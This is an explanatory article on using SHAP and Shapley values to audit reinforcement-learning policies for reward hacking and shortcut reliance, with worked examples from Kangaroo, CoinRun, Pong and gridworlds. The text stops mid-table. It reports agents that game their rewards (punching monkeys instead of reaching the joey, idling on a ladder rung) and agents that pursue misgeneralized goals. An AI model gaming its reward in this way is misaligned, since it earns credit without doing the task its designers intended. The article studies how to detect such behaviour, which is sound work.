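# Using SHAP to check whether reinforcement-learning policies rely on meaningful features or on reward-hacking shortcuts

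## Reward hacking, shortcuts and the question a SHAP audit asks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. Training produces a policy, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights which observations drive its actions. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that divide one output of a model among its inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists it among the tools that researchers first built to explain classifiers and later applied to agents. Engineers and clinicians now run SHAP audits to check whether a trained policy responds to the quantities it should or to some accident of its training environment.

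### States, actions, rewards and policies

The Atari game Kangaroo can illustrate all the terms used in this section. The player steers a mother kangaroo from the bottom floor towards the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. On the way she climbs ladders, picks fruit and punches monkeys.

The state is what the agent observes at one moment, either the raw screen image or a list of measured quantities. Each quantity, such as the mother's height on the screen, is a feature. *OCAtari* (2023), a toolkit that turns Atari games into lists of objects, supplies the player, the child, the platforms, the ladders, the fruit, the bell and the projectiles, along with the displays for score, lives and time. The actions are the joystick moves and the punch. The reward is the number of points the game awards after each action.

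An agent that cared only about the next point would never climb a ladder, so training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37% of its full value. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

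### A wrong reward and a wrong cue

Two different things can go wrong in this process, and audits often run them together.

In reward hacking, the fault lies in the reward as written. According to its manual, the aim of the Atari game Kangaroo is to reach the joey, but the points are only loosely tied to that aim. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that punching monkeys earned a higher cumulative reward than climbing to the joey, and that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a collection of modified Atari games, reported a 4.5-fold difference in score.

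The reward values only partly explain this behaviour. HackAtari removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and agents trained on that version scored zero. They learned to reach the joey only when they also started each game on a randomly chosen floor, sometimes close to it. Agents that started on the bottom floor apparently never got far enough by trial and error to discover that reaching the joey earned a reward. It is also uncertain whether punching earns the highest possible score under the written reward. In the concept-bottleneck experiments, agents that received extra reward for progress towards the joey averaged 4,050 game points, while similar agents without it averaged 2,777. The guided agents also used a trimmed list of features, so the extra reward may not account for the whole difference. Punching is still reward hacking because it earns a high score through behaviour that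 the game's designers did not intend.

A reward function learned from human judgements can fail in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an older experiment on the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward function also gave reward for states from which success looked likely, and the agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely.

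In shortcut reliance, the reward is right but the policy relies on the wrong cue. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran competently to the right-hand end but mostly skipped the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes one such agent jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

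Reliance on a shortcut comes in degrees. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far right touched it somewhat more often than that. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels touched it much more often.

Goal misgeneralization and causal confusion both overlap with shortcut reliance. In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In causal confusion, a policy trained to copy an expert learns to respond to something that correlates with the expert's actions instead of what causes them.

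In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the clearest distinction between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking. Their agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and accumulated negative rewards, even though the reward was specified correctly and the agent could observe it. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure to generalize but involves no wrong goal.

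The textbook example of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) restates this example with the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

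An audit of features can detect shortcuts more directly than reward hacking. A policy relies on a shortcut when the wrong feature drives its actions, whereas reward hacking depends on which behaviour earns reward, and a hacking policy may respond to meaningful features. In the game Kangaroo, an agent that punches monkeys for points has to track where the monkeys are, as does one that punches them only to clear the way to the joey. The repairs also differ. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agents' behaviour in Kangaroo by adding to the reward, after which the agents completed the level every time, whereas in CoinRun the correction came from more varied training levels.

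### Why the score and the recordings can look fine

Return cannot reveal a faulty reward, because return is the sum of that reward. The unguided Kangaroo agents scored about 91 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, yet they did not complete the levels. Measuring the problem required a metric separate from the reward, the level-completion rate. Anyone who watches a video game for a minute will also notice such a problem, but an exploit in a log of valve settings or drug doses can look like ordinary operation.

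A policy that relies on a shortcut may behave the same as a sound one for as long as the correlation behind the shortcut holds. In Shah and colleagues' formal account, training picks one function from a large family, and two members of that family can both score well on the training data but behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had been equally good guides in training, so no record of the training behaviour could have shown which one the agent was using.

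The worse policy can even score better on held-out recordings. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from a driving-simulator experiment that compared two networks, identical except that one saw the car's past trajectory. The network with the history predicted the expert's driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance and had 6.49 collisions to the other network's 3.38. These results come from imitation learning and apply only partly to reinforcement learning, because a copied policy first faces the consequences of its own actions when it is deployed, while a reinforcement-learning agent faces them throughout training, where braking only when the brake light is on would have reduced its reward. The shortcuts that survive reinforcement learning are mainly those that always work in the training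 environment, such as heading for the end of the level because the coin is always there.

*GRAIL* (2026) reports a different hidden fault in agents playing the game Kangaroo. The agents learn the meaning of spatial terms such as "left of the ladder" while they learn to play. Some earned reasonable returns even though the meanings they learned were systematically wrong, for instance by judging their position against a ladder on another platform. The paper gives only a handful of representative cases, which show that the fault occurs but not how often.

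### The Shapley value

If neither the score nor the recordings show whether the policy relies on a shortcut, the only option left that doesn't change the environment is to examine how the policy's output depends on its inputs. SHAP does this with a method from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide a payoff they produce together.

Let $F$ be the set of players, and let $v(C)$ be the payoff that a group $C$ of them obtains without the others. When player $i$ joins the group, the payoff changes by $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$, the player's marginal contribution. That number depends on who is already there. The Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could arrive:

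$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before player $i$.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. The payoff is 1 if a group of parties can pass the motion and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass it alone and any two can. For party C the sum runs as follows:

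| Parties already present | Weight | C's marginal contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1/3, and the same sum gives 1/3 for A and for B, so C's two seats carry as much voting power as the 49 held by each of the other parties. If two seats move from B to A, the parties hold 51, 47 and 2. A's value then rises to 1 and C's drops to 0, although C still has two seats. A Shapley value describes a player's place in a particular game, so it can change even if the player stays the same.

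The case for this way of dividing rests on four axioms, which Shapley proved in 1953 that only his formula satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, so the division leaves nothing over.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every group receive equal values.
- Linearity: if a new game's payoff is a weighted sum of two games' payoffs, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.
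- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff of any group receives zero.

The null-player axiom cannot be dropped, because splitting the total equally among all features satisfies the other three axioms but credits features the model does not use.

When Shapley values are used to explain a policy, the features are the players and an output of the policy is the payoff. As an invented example, suppose a Kangaroo policy has only two features, the distance to the nearest monkey and the distance to the joey, and in some state it punches with probability 0.90. The probability would be 0.20 if neither distance were known, 0.70 with only the monkey's distance, and 0.30 with only the joey's. Adding the monkey's distance raises the probability by 0.50 if it is added first and by 0.60 if it is added second, so that feature gets the average, 0.55. The joey's distance raises it by 0.10 or 0.20,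 so that feature gets 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

Two features form four possible groups, and twenty form more than a million. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the amount of computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. Practitioners therefore estimate the values, for instance with a sampling method called KernelSHAP.

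### From attributions to a verdict

Auditing numerical features with SHAP rests on the premise that attributions can reveal whether a policy relies on task-relevant or spurious evidence. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same premise to policies that steer from camera images, comparing attribution maps over the images. The reasoning behind a SHAP audit has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

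The auditor begins by listing the features that a sound policy should use. In Kangaroo these would include the mother's position, the nearest ladder, the joey and any coconut about to land, but not the score display. A list for an industrial policy is similar. *COOL-MC* (2026) examines a policy that schedules maintenance for several bridges. One of the policy's inputs exists only to set up the starting state, so it was expected to play no part in later decisions. Drawing up such a list assumes that somebody knows what good behaviour requires, and that each feature carries the information its name suggests and does not stand in for something else.

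Next, the auditor computes the attributions. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for a controller of industrial air compressors at three levels of detail. They averaged SHAP values over many inputs to rank the features, plotted each feature's SHAP values against its raw values to see the shape of the relationship, and broke single decisions down into each feature's contribution. Here the auditor assumes that a SHAP value measures how much the policy's output depends on the feature, and that the chosen states represent those that matter.

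The next step is to compare the ranking with the list. In the bridge study, the set-up feature ranked last across all 22,394 states that the policy could reach, as expected, and the calendar year and the year of the budget cycle ranked highest. (The ranking used gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input alters the output, not SHAP.) A policy that relies on the calendar may be budgeting sensibly, or it may be letting bridges decay because the period that counts towards its return is about to end. This comparison assumes that a sound policy and a faulty one would produce visibly different attributions.

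Last, the auditor draws a conclusion about the policy. Bezold and colleagues found that system pressure and demand forecasts dominated their controller's decisions, while the state of individual compressors was secondary. They judged the policy physically plausible based on this finding and on direct tests with altered inputs. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* makes a narrower claim. It matches the influential features of a steroid-dosing policy to their clinical meaning, and treats the SHAP values as an explanation of the learned policy, not as evidence that a treatment works. To conclude that a policy is safe to use, an auditor must also assume that the pattern found in the examined states will persist in states the policy has not encountered, and that a policy which responds to the right features is also pursuing the right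 aim.

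## How SHAP values are computed for a policy

A Shapley value depends on the payoff of every group of features, including groups that leave most features out. But a neural-network policy accepts only complete observations, so an auditor cannot withhold a feature, such as the height of a falling coconut, and see what the policy does. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), instead fills in the missing features with values from recorded observations. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any policy.

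### KernelSHAP step by step

The auditor begins by collecting background data, the recorded observations that supply the replacement values. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues recorded what trained agents observed over 10 episodes (complete runs of a task). For simulated robots that swim, hop or walk, this produced 10,000 observations per task. They then cut each set down to between 1 and 1,000 rows, either by drawing rows at random or by clustering, which groups similar observations and keeps the centre of each group. Clustering gave smaller errors than random sampling.

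The next step is to choose coalitions, which are subsets of the features that are treated as known while all other features are treated as absent. The simulated robot Swimmer has 8 features and therefore 256 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The four-legged robot Ant has 27 features and more than 134 million coalitions, so KernelSHAP has to sample them. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) draws coalitions with a probability proportional to the kernel weight defined below, and always includes the empty coalition and the full one.

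For each coalition, KernelSHAP builds complete observations by keeping the present features at their values in the state being explained and filling in the absent ones from the background rows. It feeds these observations to the policy and averages the outputs to get the coalition's payoff, $v(z)$. With 8 features and 100 background rows, explaining a single state takes about 25,000 queries to the policy.

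This procedure ignores relationships between features. A filled-in observation may put the ball at the top of the screen and the opponent at the bottom, even if the two always move together in play. Values computed this way are called marginal SHAP values. Conditional SHAP values use only replacements that are likely given the features that are present.

In the last step, KernelSHAP fits a linear model that predicts each coalition's payoff from which features it contains:

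$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j z_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimizes the squared differences between $g(z)$ and $v(z)$, each multiplied by the kernel weight

$$w(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. The fitted coefficients $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ are the SHAP values.

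Coalitions that contain very few features or almost all of them get the highest weight. With 8 features, a coalition of one or seven features has a weight of 0.125, twenty times that of a coalition of four. The 16 coalitions of size one or seven together account for 44% of the total weight. They are also the easiest to interpret, because a coalition of one shows what a feature does alone, and a coalition of seven shows what the policy does without one feature.

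The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which makes their weights infinite. The linear model therefore has to match those two payoffs exactly. This makes $\phi_0$ equal the average output over the background data and makes all the coefficients together add up to the actual output, so KernelSHAP satisfies the efficiency axiom. *shapr* mentions the alternative of using a very large weight, such as a million.

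Lundberg and Lee reasoned that a regression with the right weights should give Shapley values, because a Shapley value is a difference between two averages and an average is the best least-squares estimate for a set of numbers. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that the weights they chose do give Shapley values, and that other weights lead to other recognizable coefficients.

The derivation in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that the agreement is exact only if the regression includes every coalition. With a sample of coalitions, the result is an estimate. Even an exact result depends on the background data, because different rows define different payoffs. Two auditors can therefore run the same software on the same policy in the same state and get different SHAP values without either making a mistake.

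### A worked example

Take an invented policy for a game like Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The policy outputs a height for its own paddle:

$$\text{output} = 0.8 \times \text{enemy position} + 0.2 \times \text{ball position}$$

Both positions are heights relative to their mean in the background data. Because the enemy paddle follows the ball, its position is nearly as good a guide as the ball's. But relying on it is a shortcut that would fail against an opponent who plays differently. Suppose the enemy paddle is 8 above its mean and the ball is 10 above its own.

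| Features present | Enemy position used | Ball position used | Policy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| enemy | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| ball | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| enemy and ball | 8 | 10 | 8.4 |

In the table, absent features are set to their means. Averaging the outputs over many background rows would give the same four numbers, because the policy is linear.

Adding the enemy paddle's position raises the output by 6.4 whether it is added first (from 0 to 6.4) or second (from 2.0 to 8.4), so its SHAP value is 6.4. The ball's position adds 2.0 in either order. The two values sum to 8.4, the difference between the policy's output in this state and its average output. An auditor would conclude that about three quarters of this decision comes from the enemy paddle's position, which is the wrong feature to rely on.

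The regression gives the same answer here, with no error, because a linear model fits the four payoffs exactly. In the earlier Kangaroo example, the fit has some error. The two coefficients have to add up to 0.70, the full rise in the probability of punching, but the monkey's distance alone raises it by 0.50 and the joey's alone by 0.10, a total of only 0.60. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so least squares splits the missing 0.10 equally between the features. This gives 0.55 for the monkey's distance and 0.15 for the joey's, the same as averaging over the two arrival orders.

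For a linear policy like the paddle's, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its current value and its mean in the background data. If the enemy paddle were at its mean height, its SHAP value would be 0, although the policy would still depend on it just as much. The value would also be 0 if the auditor took all the background data from moments when the enemy paddle was 8 above its usual mean. A single state can therefore expose a shortcut but cannot rule one out, and auditors usually examine hundreds or thousands of states.

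### DeepSHAP and tree-based surrogates

KernelSHAP is slow because it queries the policy for every combination of coalition and background row. DeepSHAP, which is designed for neural networks, needs far less computation. It runs the current observation and a background observation through the network, then passes the difference between the two outputs backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the inputs. However, the rules for dividing the difference are approximate, and the auditor needs access to the network's weights.

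Another version, TreeSHAP, quickly computes exact values for models built from decision trees. Since a policy is usually a neural network, the auditor must first train a tree-based model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The SHAP values then describe the surrogate, which may produce the same actions from different inputs. In recordings where the enemy paddle always stays level with the ball, a surrogate of the paddle policy could learn to use only the ball's position. It would reproduce the policy's moves almost perfectly, and the audit would miss the shortcut. Imitation also gets harder as tasks grow. Engelhardt and colleagues note that researchers often use decision trees to mimic agents with fewer than ten inputs and a single action, but that a simple tree can be difficult or impossible to find for robots such as Ant.

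### Actions, probabilities, value estimates and returns

SHAP divides a number among the input features, and a reinforcement-learning agent produces several numbers that could be used. When actions are continuous, such as a paddle height or the torque on a joint, SHAP can be applied to the action itself. This doesn't work for discrete actions, because SHAP averages outputs and an average of action codes is meaningless. For example, if a program codes left as 0, stay as 1 and right as 2, the average of left and right is stay. The usual solution is to attribute the probability of one action instead.

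Many training methods also produce a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. An auditor can apply SHAP to that estimate as easily as to the policy. The last option is to explain the return the agent actually earns. This takes much more computation because the auditor has to run the agent in its environment for each coalition, so Engelhardt and colleagues left it for future work.

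Early applied studies ran the SHAP software on either the policy or the value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that SHAP values for the policy and for the value function mean different things. Its framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), separates them and adds a way to attribute the return. A 2025 extension by Beechey and colleagues distinguishes three targets: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what return it gets) and predictions (what return somebody expects it to get).

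Each target has its own characteristic function, the rule that assigns a payoff to each coalition $C$. Let $s$ be the state under examination, $s_C$ the values of the known features in that state, and $S$ a random state, drawn according to how often the agent visits each one. For behaviour, the payoff is

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid S) \;\middle|\; S_C = s_C\right]$$

When only some features of state $s$ are known, SHAP averages the policy's probability of action $a$ over all states that match $s$ on those features. These averages define the policy closest to the original, by mean squared difference in action probabilities, among all policies that use only the known features. For continuous actions, SHAP averages the action itself instead of its probability.

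For predictions, the formula is the same except that it averages the value estimate $\hat{v}$:

$$\hat{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{v}(S) \;\middle|\; S_C = s_C\right]$$

For outcomes, the agent has to act on incomplete information and take the consequences:

$$\tilde{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The policy $\pi_C$ chooses actions with probabilities $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$ in state $s$ and follows the original policy everywhere else. Any change in return therefore comes from withholding information from the agent in state $s$.

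All three formulas use conditional averages, although SVERL also allows marginal ones, which the standard SHAP software uses. Computing conditional averages requires knowing how often the agent visits each state. Beechey and colleagues could calculate or accurately estimate this for small games, the largest of which was a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. A later method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values for larger problems.

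### A gridworld in which the three explanations differ

One example is a gridworld, a simple map made of cells. It has five cells and two features, the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. Cells 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal, and cell 1 lies just west of cell 2. The agent starts in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability. It loses 1 point for every action, even if a wall blocks the move, and earns 10 for reaching the goal. Under the best policy, the agent goes east from cell 1 and north from every other cell, and never enters cell 5. It spends one seventh of its time in cell 1 and two sevenths in each of cells 2, 3 and 4.

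If the agent is in cell 1 and observes neither coordinate, it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the wall to the north. On average it needs seven attempts to leave the cell and three more moves to reach the goal, so the expected return is 0. If it observes $x$, it must be in cell 1, the only cell it visits in that column, so it goes east at once for a return of 6. If it observes only $y$, it could be in cell 1 or cell 2, and cell 2 is twice as likely. It therefore goes east with probability 1/3, and the expected return is 4.

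Beechey and colleagues give these probabilities and returns. Applying their definitions to an accurate value function fills in the last column.

| Cell 1 | Probability of going east (behaviour) | Expected return (outcome) | Predicted return (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither coordinate known | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| only $x$ known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| only $y$ known | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| both known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
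| **Shapley value of $x$** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of $y$** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

For behaviour, $x$ counts eight times as much as $y$. For the outcome, it counts only twice as much, because knowing $y$ makes the agent slightly more likely to go east, and even that small increase saves it four wasted moves on average. For the prediction, both values are negative, because both coordinates show that the agent is far from the goal.

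Explaining the value function can therefore mislead an auditor studying the policy. In another gridworld from Beechey and colleagues, the best action is north in every cell, so the policy does not depend on either coordinate, and neither coordinate affects the return. But when they applied Shapley values to the value function, the $y$ coordinate received −0.5 in one of the starting cells because that cell is in the row further from the goal. An auditor who took this for an explanation of the policy would wrongly report that the policy relies on $y$.

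Prediction values can also miss features that affect the outcome. In Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the value estimate is 0 in every state and every square receives a prediction value of 0. Yet in a position where the agent must block or lose, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome values.

### Which target to use for shortcuts and which for reward hacking

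An auditor looking for shortcuts should compute SHAP values for the policy's behaviour, because a policy may take the right actions in training but base them on the wrong feature. SHAP values for the outcome can miss this. Beechey and colleagues describe an autonomous car that follows a road sign at a junction where both turnings lead to the destination by equally short routes. The sign determines which way the car turns, so it receives credit for the behaviour but none for the outcome. If one of the routes closed, the car's dependence on the sign would affect the outcome.

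Looking at the probability of only one action can also give an incomplete picture. In one cell of a third gridworld, the $x$ coordinate contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action. But it also raises the probability of the worst action, and the two coordinates contribute equally to the return. When actions are discrete, an auditor should therefore compute SHAP values for all the actions that matter, including ones the agent rarely chooses.

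Outcome values are more relevant to reward hacking, which depends on which behaviour earns reward. In Kangaroo, they would presumably show that the monkeys' positions contribute heavily to the agent's points. That would be a clue for an auditor who knows the aim is to reach the joey. But a high outcome value means only that a feature helps the agent score, and the score may reward the wrong behaviour.

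One way around this would be to compute outcome values twice, once for the points and once for a measure of what the designers wanted, such as completing the level. If the monkeys mattered a lot for the points but very little for completing the level, that would be fairly direct evidence of reward hacking. Beechey and colleagues mention that their framework can be extended to outcomes other than the return, but they don't try this in either paper. The designers would also need a good second measure, and if they had one, comparing it with the points might reveal the problem without Shapley values.

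Prediction values show which features the value function associates with future reward. This may suggest where to look for an exploit, but it does not show what the policy responds to.

### Explaining the network or explaining the pursuit of reward

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, object to explaining actions at all. Most methods for explaining agents that see images look for the parts of the image that the network needs to produce the same action, which they call action matching. They argue that this explains the neural network but not the agent, because the agent was trained to get reward and its actions were only a means to it.

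Yang and colleagues support this with two thought experiments. In the first, a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15, and both actions earn the same reward. A method that tries to reproduce 0.12 exactly may highlight details that affect only the choice between the two. In the second, two agents see the same balls and both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid one. Yang and colleagues say action matching would give the same explanation for both.

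The second example is less convincing than the first. An attribution depends on how the output changes when features are hidden, as well as on the action the agent took. Hiding the ball on the left should change the avoiding agent's action but have little effect on the catching agent's, so SHAP values could distinguish the two.

As an alternative, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to produce a mask that dims parts of the image. They trained it so that the original policy, acting on the masked image, would receive the same reward as with the full image, and they added a penalty to keep the visible area small. The main version considered only the reward from the next step, and another version extended this to ten steps.

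They tested this in Duckietown, a driving simulator whose reward favours speed and keeping to the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. Reward matching highlighted mostly the right white line. They then removed the lines one at a time and measured the return over 100 random seeds. The policy drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right line.

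Yang and colleagues also checked that the difference came from what the mask was trained to match, not from the training method. When they used the same method to match actions, the yellow line was highlighted again. They then trained a new policy on a road without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They conclude that the highlight must be spurious, since the line had played no part in the training. This second test is weaker, because a network that has never seen a yellow line may well react to one when it appears.

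Their own measurements suggest the yellow line did affect the original policy's exact actions. When they removed it, the actions on masked images diverged further from the actions on full images, and when they painted two extra yellow lines, the actions diverged less. They suggest the line helps fix the car's position. Action matching may therefore have correctly identified what influenced the steering, even though that influence made little difference to the reward.

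The two methods scored about the same on the Atari games. A policy that could see only what the mask left visible averaged 2,802 points in Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. In Space Invaders, the averages were 738 and 740, respectively. The argument against action matching relies mostly on the thought experiments and one driving task.

These experiments used trained masks over images and did not test SHAP. The argument still applies to SHAP values of an action, which also measure influence on the network's output. A large SHAP value for the yellow line would show that the line affects the steering, but not that the car needs it to drive well. SVERL's outcome values are the closest Shapley equivalent to reward matching.

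Someone looking for shortcuts, however, should measure influence on the output, as action matching does. A feature that slightly changes the actions without causing harm on the training road may cause trouble on a different one, and a method designed to ignore that feature would give no warning. Reward matching also takes the written reward as given, so if that reward is faulty, it would highlight whatever the agent needs for its exploit. Yang and colleagues recommend using the two approaches to complement each other, and acknowledge that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do.

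### Global importance and the usual plots

Each run of KernelSHAP gives one SHAP value per feature for one state and one output. An audit of 1,000 states in Swimmer, which has 8 features and 2 motor outputs, produces 16,000 values, so auditors rely on summaries and plots.

The most common summary is global importance, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ over $N$ states:

$$FI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\phi_j^{(n)}\right|$$

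Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. In the paddle example they would cancel completely, because deviations above the mean position balance those below it. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for their conditional values, the signed average for behaviour and predictions over the states the agent visits is zero for every feature and every policy. Signed averages of outcome values can still be informative. When the researchers hid features in every cell of the five-cell gridworld instead of just one, these averages were 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

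A feature's global importance depends on how much the feature varies and how strongly the policy responds to it. If the ball moved four times as far from its mean as the enemy paddle did, the two would have equal importance in the paddle policy, despite their coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. Global importance can also hide a shortcut that the policy uses only occasionally. A feature with a SHAP value of 5 in 10 out of 1,000 states, and 0 in the rest, has a global importance of only 0.05.

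Many agents control several things at once, and a feature may matter for one of them and not for another. In Swimmer, the sideways speed of the front tip has a large effect on the first motor but hardly any on the second. The outputs may also have very different ranges, in which case a simple average would mostly reflect the output with the largest numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore divide each importance by the standard deviation of the action it refers to, and then average over the $A$ action dimensions:

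$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{FI_{j,i}}{\sigma_i}$$

$FI_{j,i}$ is the importance of feature $j$ for action dimension $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that action. The division matters for a hypothetical car whose steering output has a standard deviation of 0.1 and whose throttle output has a standard deviation of 2.

| Feature | Importance for steering | Importance for throttle | Simple average | Average after dividing |
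|---|---|---|---|---|
| lane position | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| engine temperature | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.305 | 0.2 |

The simple average ranks engine temperature first, while the corrected average ranks lane position first. Averaging across actions can still cause an audit to miss important features. The Ant benchmark has eight action dimensions, so a feature that strongly affects only one joint keeps just an eighth of its importance in the average. Checking the importances for each action separately avoids overlooking it.

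A dependence plot shows each state as a point, with a feature's raw value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For the enemy position in the paddle example, the points would form a straight line with a slope of 0.8. A flat band means that the feature hardly affects the output, and a sudden step means that the policy switches its behaviour at some threshold. If states with the same feature value have widely different SHAP values, the effect depends on other features as well. A global importance ranking does not show these patterns, so it cannot distinguish a policy that brakes gradually as an obstacle gets closer from one that brakes at a single arbitrary distance.

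A single-decision plot starts from the average output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the output in the chosen state. For the paddle, it would start at 0, rise by 6.4 for the enemy and by 2.0 for the ball, and end at 8.4. Auditors use such plots to examine decisions that look strange, but people can easily invent convincing explanations for those decisions afterwards. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the values of the $x$ and $y$ coordinates in a taxi-driving game and gave a plausible reason why $y$ should matter more. They corrected the error in the 2025 version and explained that they had considered only some of the coalitions that go into a Shapley value.

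Because an agent acts repeatedly, an auditor can also plot SHAP values over an episode. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering did this in 2021 for a simulated car. Their plot has one row per input, with colour showing the SHAP value and the horizontal axis showing distance travelled. Engelhardt and colleagues drew separate curves for each feature and each motor in Swimmer, and they warn about a common misreading of such curves.

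In their plot, the SHAP value of the tip's sideways speed for the first motor is high at first, drops steeply around the tenth time step and rises again around the twenty-fifth. These changes occur because the action itself switches from positive to negative and back. SHAP values add up to the difference between the current action and the average one, so when the action jumps, the SHAP values of the features that contribute most to it have to jump too. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the feature has started to do harm. Similarly, if the enemy in the paddle game moved from 8 above its mean to 8 below, its SHAP value would go from 6.4 to −6.4, but the policy would depend on it exactly as much as before.

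## What theory says an attribution can and cannot show

A shortcut is correlated with the feature that a sound policy would use, so every shortcut audit has to deal with correlated features. Marginal and conditional SHAP values can disagree when features are correlated. In the paddle example, where the enemy paddle follows the ball, marginal SHAP can give all the credit to the enemy's position, while conditional SHAP can split it almost equally between the enemy's position and the ball's.

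### Two features that move together

Suppose the auditor standardises both heights to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the heights follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.99. The policy outputs the enemy's height and ignores the ball. In the state being examined, both heights equal 1.

| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
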